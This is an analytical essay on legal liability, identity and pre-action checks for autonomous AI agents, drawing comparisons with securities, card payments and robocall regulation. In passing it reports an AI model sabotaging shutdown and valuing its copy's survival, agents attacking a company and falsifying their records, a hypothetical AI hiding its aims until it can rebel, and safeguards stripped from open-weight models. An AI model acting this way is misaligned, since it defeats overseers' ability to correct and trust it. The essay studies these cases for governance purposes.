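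The comparison with an employee is limited because an employee fears prison, and a developer can retrain or delete a model, which an employer can't do to a person. Arbel and colleagues answer the charge of anthropomorphism by saying their argument requires only that an agent pursue goals and change its behavior when incentives change. The agent doesn't have to feel fear or be conscious.

A sanction also has to reach the right agent. In one thought experiment, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If the twins share goals and don't mind which of them achieves them, the law has to punish both. The law therefore has to identify agents by their goals, which may not match any one model or running copy.

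It is uncertain what an AI treats as itself. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that this was their only copy and that they would never run again. This hints that some models treat the survival of a copy as their own survival. But o3 resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself", so the results may depend heavily on wording.

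### A company run by AIs

Their solution to both identity problems is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A person registers the A-corp and discloses that she owns it.
2. She gives its secret digital key to an AI manager.
3. The manager issues limited permissions to other AIs. One may read network settings, for example, while another may spend up to $100.
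4. A bank or shop checks each permission against a public registry before it deals with the agent.
5. The law treats anything an AI does with a valid permission as the A-corp's own act.

This gives victims a thin identity to follow, from the act to the A-corp and then to its owner. The owner would normally lose no more than her stake, but courts could make her pay more if, for example, she had given the company too little capital or used it to hide fraud. Arbel and colleagues are less clear about her privacy. They want changes of ownership to go on public record, but they also compare the system to credit cards, which don't reveal a customer's identity to a shop unless a legal process requires it.

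The digital certificate works well for contracts but less well for the stray test. Arbel and colleagues write that the law should treat an act as an A-corp's only if the A-corp used its certificate. But an agent can run a port scan without one, and taken literally, this rule would mean that the scan of the neighbour was not the A-corp's act. Courts would have to accept other evidence, such as server logs, and the neighbour would again have to trace the agent.

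### Would competition make A-corps behave?

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge by itself. Almost any goal requires resources, and an AI needs computing power just to run. If A-corps hold these resources, an AI manager has good reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals.

Suppose one copy of Claude controls an A-corp's key and has been told to book a flight to Istanbul, while another copy has been told to book one to Copenhagen. The first could let the second research taxi prices, but if it handed over full control, the second might spend the money on the wrong trip. A-corps that make such mistakes would run out of money. Those that survive should act like single agents and avoid harming people, because paying damages would use up resources they need.

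No A-corp exists yet, so there is no direct evidence. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models change their choices as legal penalties change. This shows that models can take a penalty into account, but not that an organisation of them would do so for years.

The Hugging Face attack gives some evidence in both directions. The threat of disqualification affected the agents' behavior, but they responded by attacking another company, and some falsified records. An A-corp threatened with damages might also hide what it did.

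Limited liability creates another problem. Suppose an A-corp can earn $20,000 from a shortcut that has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of harm. If it has only $50,000, its expected loss is about $5,000, so the shortcut is profitable. It would need about $200,000 in assets for the expected loss to match the gain. Judgment-proof operators present the same problem, and an owner could make it worse by regularly withdrawing the profits. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might take everything as dividends, but suggest that a rational owner might instead let successful AI managers spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Many owners would probably prefer to keep the money, so the law would need to set a minimum level of capital.

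Competition may not favour careful A-corps either. If careful ones grow by 8% a year and careless ones by 12%, and lawsuits destroy 1% of the careless ones each year, the careless group's total assets will reach about 2.8 times their original level after ten years, and the careful group's about 2.2 times. Lawsuits would have to destroy more than about 3.6% of the careless group each year for the careful group to grow faster. Competition could therefore make A-corps good at protecting their own money without making them safe for other people. It would do both only if victims usually detected the harm and won their cases.

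Arbel and colleagues also consider an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to rebel. An A-corp could help it accumulate money in the meantime. They reply that the law could monitor and confiscate that money, that being able to grow rich legitimately makes rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would defend the system they profit from. This is plausible for an AI that mainly wants things it can buy. But courts can confiscate assets only while they are stronger than the A-corp, and other A-corps might side with the rebelling AI if they run on the same model.

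Another worry is that successful A-corps could come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that without A-corps, the profits from automation might go to a few AI companies, whereas governments could tax A-corps and share the money, and voters could restrict what A-corps do. Their answer depends on voters keeping control of policy, which would be harder if A-corps could spend their wealth on politics.

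Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues think compulsory registration would make such businesses a tool against crime. To deal with A-corps that move to lax countries, they would control access to US markets and computing power. Their plan therefore relies on keeping unregistered agents out as well as punishing registered ones.

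### Agents that obey the law

Another approach is to build agents that refuse to break the law, whoever owns them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues for agents that would refuse even when breaking the law would benefit their principals. They base this on the law of agency, which has always assumed that human agents have their own duty to obey the law. Without that duty, a principal could profit from crimes by having someone else commit them.

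Law-following design is meant to prevent harm, and unlike a lawsuit, it could still work after an agent loses its owner. If Lucy's developer had successfully trained it to obey the law, Lucy would presumably keep doing so on its rented server. However, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to train the refusals away. Arbel and colleagues cite a case in which users removed most of the safeguards from a model OpenAI had released. Law-following design is therefore more promising for accidents and runaway agents than for the intruder.

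Obeying the law can also require facts that an agent doesn't have. In the paid test, the agent needs to know whether the shop has consented, and in the stray test it may sincerely believe that the neighbour's address belongs to the shop. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, which don't apply straightforwardly to AI systems, and that actions that are harmless when people do them may cause harm at an AI's speed or scale. One person checking a shop's prices every hour does no harm, but a million agents checking every second could shut down the site without breaking any rule written for individuals.

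Law-following design still depends on inspection to find out whether it works, because an agent may know a rule and still break it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task before they joined in. Developers would have to test agents in situations where breaking the law is useful, and keep monitoring them after release.

### Refusing service and computing power

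Services could instead refuse to deal with agents that don't identify themselves. Arbel and colleagues doubt that all services would do this voluntarily, since some businesses prefer anonymous customers and others would rather not ask. Pedestrians also can't choose which AI-driven cars they encounter. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require registration for any agent that takes significant actions in public, and require businesses to check it. A business that didn't check could share liability for any harm the agent caused. A narrower version would cover only high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

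*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system designed to exclude ownerless agents. An agent with unclear ownership can't register. An agent that loses contact with its principal loses its authority when its credential expires or it goes too long without checking in, and every participating service then refuses it. If credentials lasted 30 days, the dead owner's archive agent would lose access within about a month. A short deadline limits the damage but could also cut off a useful agent during a network failure.

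This makes attribution a condition of access, so the service doesn't have to judge the agent's request or find anyone to punish. But Lucy could still probe the shop's public website or use a credential stolen from a registered agent.

Hosting companies could cut off an ownerless agent's computing power. Arbel and colleagues argue that sellers of computing power would prefer registered A-corps as customers, because a contract with one would give them legal protection. The law could go further and require hosts to verify their customers, as in the know-your-customer (KYC) proposals for cloud computing. A host would still need to notice when a verified customer had died or lost control of an agent, which would probably mean examining what the server was doing. Such checks would also miss small models on home computers, so they would do more to limit the number and power of an ownerless agent's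 copies than to prevent such agents from existing.

| Measure | Main approach | Could it restrain Lucy? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of each handoff | Attribution | No | They may show what happened without settling who was at fault |
| A-corps | Attribution, with sanctions on the AI's resources | Only if Lucy needs one to do business | Some have too little to lose |
| Law-following agents | Prevention, with inspection to test it | Yes, if the training lasts | Users can remove the training |
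| Refusing unidentified agents | Prevention, using attribution | Partly | Public websites and stolen credentials |
| Checks by hosting companies | Prevention, with some inspection | Partly | Private and hacked computers |

None of the measures that could restrain Lucy would compensate the neighbour for its $240,000 loss. If Lucy got past them, the neighbour would have to bear the loss itself or claim on its own insurance.

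## How do identity and checking work together in markets, payments and telephony?

An ownerless agent like Lucy might be able to rent a server, but it couldn't send an order directly to a US stock exchange. Exchanges take orders only from brokers and dealers registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Since 2011, those firms have also had to check each order automatically before it reaches the exchange. Similar systems for card payments and phone calls handle billions of automated actions, too many for people to review.

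### Checks before each order

The SEC's market access rule covers a broker's own trades and those of customers who trade through it, including customers whose programs place the orders. The broker's systems must be reasonably designed to block:

- orders with a wrong price or size, and likely duplicates;
- orders that would take the customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
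- orders that the broker or customer is not allowed to place;
- orders from anyone without authority to use the system.

*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires brokers to check orders for wrong prices and for breaches of customers' credit limits. A broker can spot a wrong price from the order alone, but it must know whose order it is to apply a credit limit, so the rule needs both inspection and attribution. The rule also gives the broker direct and exclusive control of these checks, with limited exceptions, so a hedge fund can't switch off the check on its own orders.

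EU rules have required a more detailed trace since January 2018. When an investment firm reports a trade to its regulator, it must state which person or algorithm made the investment decision and which was responsible for carrying it out. The firm identifies each algorithm by a code that it can't reuse for another program or trading strategy. The other party to the trade doesn't receive this information.

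The code identifies a trading program, while an agent ID identifies one running copy. If eight servers are supposed to run the same program, their trades carry the same code. A regulator could use the code to find out which strategy moved a price, but not to discover that one server was running an outdated version.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Outdated software on one of eight servers ruined Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new order-routing software in July 2012 missed the eighth server, which still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones, and a counter was supposed to stop it once the order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function.

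The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server, which kept sending small orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but staff didn't generally review such messages. Its risk monitor showed the growing positions but couldn't stop new orders, and anyone watching it had to remember the limits. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, which Knight hadn't connected to its order system. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, so if they grew at a steady rate, an automatic limit would have stopped the orders within a second. Staff then removed the new software from the seven servers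 where it worked, which spread the fault to those servers.

The exchanges knew these orders came from Knight, so nobody needed to trace them. Knight also bore the trading loss itself, which is as strong a financial incentive as liability can provide, yet it hadn't required a second technician to check the installation. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, in its first case under the rule, but that added less than 3% to Knight's loss. The prospect of paying probably did little because Knight's reviews had never considered that the router might malfunction.

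Knight's disaster doesn't prove that the rule works badly, because Knight had broken it, and other brokers may have blocked many similar errors that nobody heard about. But a limit also has to be low enough to work. In a later case, a firm had set its limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective", according to Mondaq's *SEC Settles Charges With Firm for Market Access Rule Violations*, and disrupted the market at least fifteen times between late 2012 and mid-2014.

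Knight couldn't simply undo its trades. Exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous ones, but the New York Stock Exchange did so in only six stocks. Some investors got worse prices because of Knight's orders, and others got better ones.

### When a shopping agent buys the wrong sofa

Card payments are much easier to reverse. Suppose a woman asks her agent for a grey sofa under $1,000, and it buys a green one for $900. She can ask her bank to dispute the charge, and the question is who then bears the loss.

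Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide evidence for such disputes. It applies signed delegation to shopping. When the buyer won't be present for the purchase, the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, works roughly as follows:

1. The agent turns her request into a list of constraints, such as a maximum price and a deadline.
2. A trusted screen, which no language model may control, shows her the constraints. She signs them, together with the agent's public key.
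3. The shop sends the agent a signed copy of the basket.
4. The agent signs two mandates, one to buy that exact basket and one to pay for it.
5. The shop checks the basket against her constraints, and the company that supplies the card credentials checks the payment. Both sides issue signed receipts.

Conventional code has to do the checking, even if a company otherwise uses AI to communicate. If the constraints the buyer signed included "grey", the shop should have refused the order for the green sofa. If she signed only "a sofa under $1,000 by Friday", the green sofa complies. The protocol doesn't cover how the agent turns a conversation into constraints, so the signed constraints could contain a misunderstanding. It also doesn't cover how banks should decide disputes or how one shopping agent might pass a mandate to another.

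Google's protocol went to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, in April 2026, but as of 28 July Lumar had found no verified use of it by outside companies in live trade. The card networks are further ahead. Visa's protocol lets shops recognise and verify agents, and Mastercard's *Agentic commerce standards* describes tokens that tie an agent to an individual user. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were making real purchases from participating European shops.

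Banks inspect these payments as well. Before a card issuer approves one, its software estimates the risk of fraud from details such as the amount, the shop, the device and the customer's usual spending. Agents remove some useful details. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) explains that the device and internet address often belong to the agent's provider, and that there is little browsing history. A thief's agent and a customer's agent could look much the same unless a token distinguishes them. Even a perfect fraud score wouldn't flag the green sofa purchase, because the customer did want to spend about $900 at a furniture shop.

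The table, based mainly on Chargeflow's guide, gives the usual outcomes under current rules. Chargeflow sells dispute services to shops, so it has a reason to emphasise what they could lose.

| What went wrong | Who normally bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Someone uses a stolen card through a verified agent with a network token | The card issuer |
| Someone's agent enters stolen card details at an ordinary checkout | The shop |
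| The customer's own agent buys the wrong item | The shop, unless it can show that the order matched her instructions and its listing |
| An agent registered with American Express makes a mistake | American Express protects eligible cardholders, but hasn't explained what happens to the shop |
| The agent pays with a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency tied to an ordinary currency | The buyer, since nobody can reverse the payment by default |

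Visa's rules have begun to shift responsibility to the customer. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent payments to 18 April. According to Chargeflow, the 24 October edition makes the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if she had made the payment herself. But Visa still uses its normal dispute process and doesn't explain how a bank should apply the new rule. The sofa's buyer would struggle to claim that she never authorised the purchase. She could claim that the sofa wasn't as described, but the shop should win if its listing said "green". Her best remedy is probably the shop's returns policy.

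Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* also says that the rules handle fraud reasonably well but are unclear when an agent misunderstands an instruction. Chargeflow adds that no US, EU or UK law in force settles whether the resulting purchase counts as unauthorised.

The card rules don't make the agent's provider pay, although the provider is often best placed to prevent misunderstandings. Visa can remove a provider from its programme, which is a serious threat if Visa can identify the bad ones. It already monitors shops by their rate of fraud reports and disputes, with a threshold of 1.5% in several regions, including the US and EU, for shops with at least 1,500 cases a month. It could calculate a similar rate for each provider. If customers disputed 0.5% of purchases by one company's agents and 3% of another's, after adjusting for what the agents bought, Visa would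 know which company to investigate without first deciding who was right in each dispute.

### Robocalls with valid signatures

Phone networks have long let callers choose the number that appears on the recipient's screen. A doctor can use this to display her clinic's number when she calls from her own phone, but a fraudster can use it to display a bank's. STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for authenticating caller identity, is meant to make that harder. The caller's phone company attaches a signed statement to the call, and the recipient's company checks the signature. The statement has one of three levels:

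- **A:** the company knows the customer and has established that she may use the number.
- **B:** the company knows the customer but hasn't established her right to the number.
- **C:** the company knows only where the call entered its network.

None of these levels depends on the purpose of the call, so a company that sells worthless car warranties can rent its own numbers and receive level A.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large phone companies to use the system on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021, and smaller ones followed. YouMail, a company that blocks unwanted calls, estimated that Americans received 50.5 billion robocalls in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024, including calls people want, such as pharmacy reminders. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about robocalls fell from over 3.4 million in fiscal year 2021 to 1.1 million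 in fiscal year 2024. Harmful calls may have become less common, but people may also have stopped answering or complaining, and the government took other action against robocalls in those years.

Many calls lose their signatures on the way because older equipment can't carry them. If a call crosses four networks and each has an 80% chance of preserving the signature, it has only a 41% chance of arriving signed. TransNexus, a telecoms software company, found that fewer than half of calls arrived signed in 2024. It has also found robocalls among calls signed at every level, including A.

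In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The calls displayed a number linked to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that signed the calls, gave them an A-level attestation without properly checking that its customer was allowed to use the number, so the calls carried valid signatures on false information.

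Tracing worked much better, although voters had heard the message before anyone could trace it. An industry group follows suspicious calls back from one phone company to the next. The state's attorney general publicly named Lingo's customer 16 days after the calls. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million.

Phone companies inspect calls too, mainly by looking for patterns such as thousands of very short calls from one number. They can block the number or label it as a likely scam. This works better when the number is genuine, because otherwise they may block or label the real owner's calls. A caller with many legitimate numbers can still switch to another one.

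The people who receive illegal calls rarely get any money. US law lets them sue for $500 a call in many cases, but they have to find a caller who can pay. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had collected only $6,790 of the $208 million in fines it had imposed on robocallers since 2015. The FCC has more power over phone companies. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 of them from a database of approved providers, and other companies must refuse calls sent directly by any unlisted provider. This gives a phone company a reason to know its customers even if the robocallers have nothing to lose.

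### A registry and a check before each act

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes something similar for AI agents. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), published in November 2026, combines a register of responsible people and companies with an automatic check before each "governed" act, meaning one taken under the agent's registered authority. In the paid test, it would work roughly like this:

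1. The security firm registers its agent with an independent registry. The public entry doesn't name the firm, but the registrar knows who it is.
2. The firm signs a mandate in a form that software can read. It limits the agent to the shop's addresses.
3. The firm and the shop sign a contract in the same form, which records the shop's consent.
4. A component called the legal interlock checks each request against both documents. It can allow the request, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person, or forward it to the system that holds the agent's full legal record.
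5. The shop has its own interlock, which applies the same contract. Software compares the two sides' signed records afterwards.

For especially serious acts, the contract can require approval from both interlocks. Each holds part of a digital credential and releases it only if its own check succeeds, like a bank account that needs two signatures.

Software can tell the paid test from the break-in because the check includes the shop's consent. The firm's mandate should also stop the stray test.

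However, the firm writes its own mandate and could make the list of addresses far too broad, as the firm in the later SEC case did with its trading limits. *Law at the Speed of AI* accepts that poor drafting could cause more harm than it prevents. The interlock also runs on the agent's side, and the paper lists forged or suppressed records among its unresolved risks. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified parts of their transcripts, so the firm would have to put the interlock where the agent couldn't alter it.

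Some rules require judgement, such as deciding whether a message is misleading. AULA would give these to a "semantic evaluator", which would presumably make many of the same mistakes as other AI monitors. It would send difficult cases to a person. If a company's agents take 200,000 governed acts a day and the interlock escalates one in 1,000, someone has to make 200 decisions a day, which takes almost seven hours at two minutes each. Anthropic's testers were already approving most of the dangerous commands after 50 prompts. The paper concedes that AULA would record a careless approval but not prevent it.

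Coverage could also be a problem, as it is for signed calls, because comparing two sides' records requires both to take part. If 60% of organisations joined and all organisations dealt with one another at random, only 36% of dealings would have an interlock on each side. An intruder could also stay outside the system and still use the shop's public website, unless the shop blocked every unregistered program.

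There is no evidence yet of how much harm AULA would prevent. University of Western Australia's *Project launch* (2026) describes four months of supercomputer simulations, introduced at an event on 3 September, with results to follow in a joint report. The university describes comparing agents with legal guardrails to agents without them, while *Law at the Speed of AI* describes comparing them to agents under today's usual controls. A comparison with today's controls would be much more informative, since almost any sensible limit should do better than none. The paper also invites governments and companies to hold confidential commercial discussions, which gives its authors a stake in the outcome.

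The closest evidence comes from researchers at Flinders University, whose work the paper summarises. They put fixed rules around four leading AI models that answered questions for public servants, and every model improved across about 12,600 scored responses. This supports keeping the rules outside the model. But the researchers tested single answers and excluded agents from their recommendations, so their results provide little evidence about an agent that might try to get around the rules.

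### What the three systems have that agents lack

| Feature | Share trading | Card payments | Phone calls | An agent on the open web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper that others can exclude | Registered broker | Bank, or agent provider in a network's programme | Phone company in the FCC's database | Usually none |
| Limits that simple software can check | Price, size and capital | Amount, token and signed constraints | Signature and calling pattern | Addresses and spending, but rarely purpose |
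| Reversal | Only for some clear errors | Often | No | Depends on the action |
| Who bears the loss at first | The broker, for its own errors | The issuer or the shop | The person called | The victim |

The company that hosts an agent's model is the nearest thing to a broker. It can see what the agent does, close the account and reserve riskier abilities for verified users. But it generally needs no licence to let agents act on the internet, and an agent that runs on a private computer bypasses it. Gong writes that a trading algorithm deals with others through brokers, exchanges or clearing members, whereas an agent might buy data from one agent, analysis from another and execution from a third. That chain may have no single point where a gatekeeper could check everything.

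Where a gatekeeper does exist, it may find it easier to refuse all agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that banks have begun blocking outside agents from customer accounts because no standard establishes what the customer authorised or who is liable for a mistake. This protects the banks, but it also shuts out customers who rely on agents because they can't easily use the banks' websites themselves.

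Checking is also easier in trading and payments because software can express many harmful actions as numbers. A $2 million limit would have stopped Knight's orders without anyone asking what they were for. A limit on the number of requests could slow a break-in, but a patient intruder needs only a few requests. Nobody can undo the copying of a customer list the way a bank can return $900.

Card networks also decide in advance who bears a loss while the parties argue. The neighbour in the stray test has to bear its $240,000 loss until it wins a lawsuit. A company that hosts agents could promise to pay the first $50,000 of any damage they do to strangers, then recover the money from the operator. That would cover the neighbour's $40,000 repair bill and give the host a reason to check its customers and watch their agents. But card networks can impose such terms because banks and shops need access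 to the networks. The neighbour has no contract with the host, so the host would have to choose to make this promise or be required to by law.
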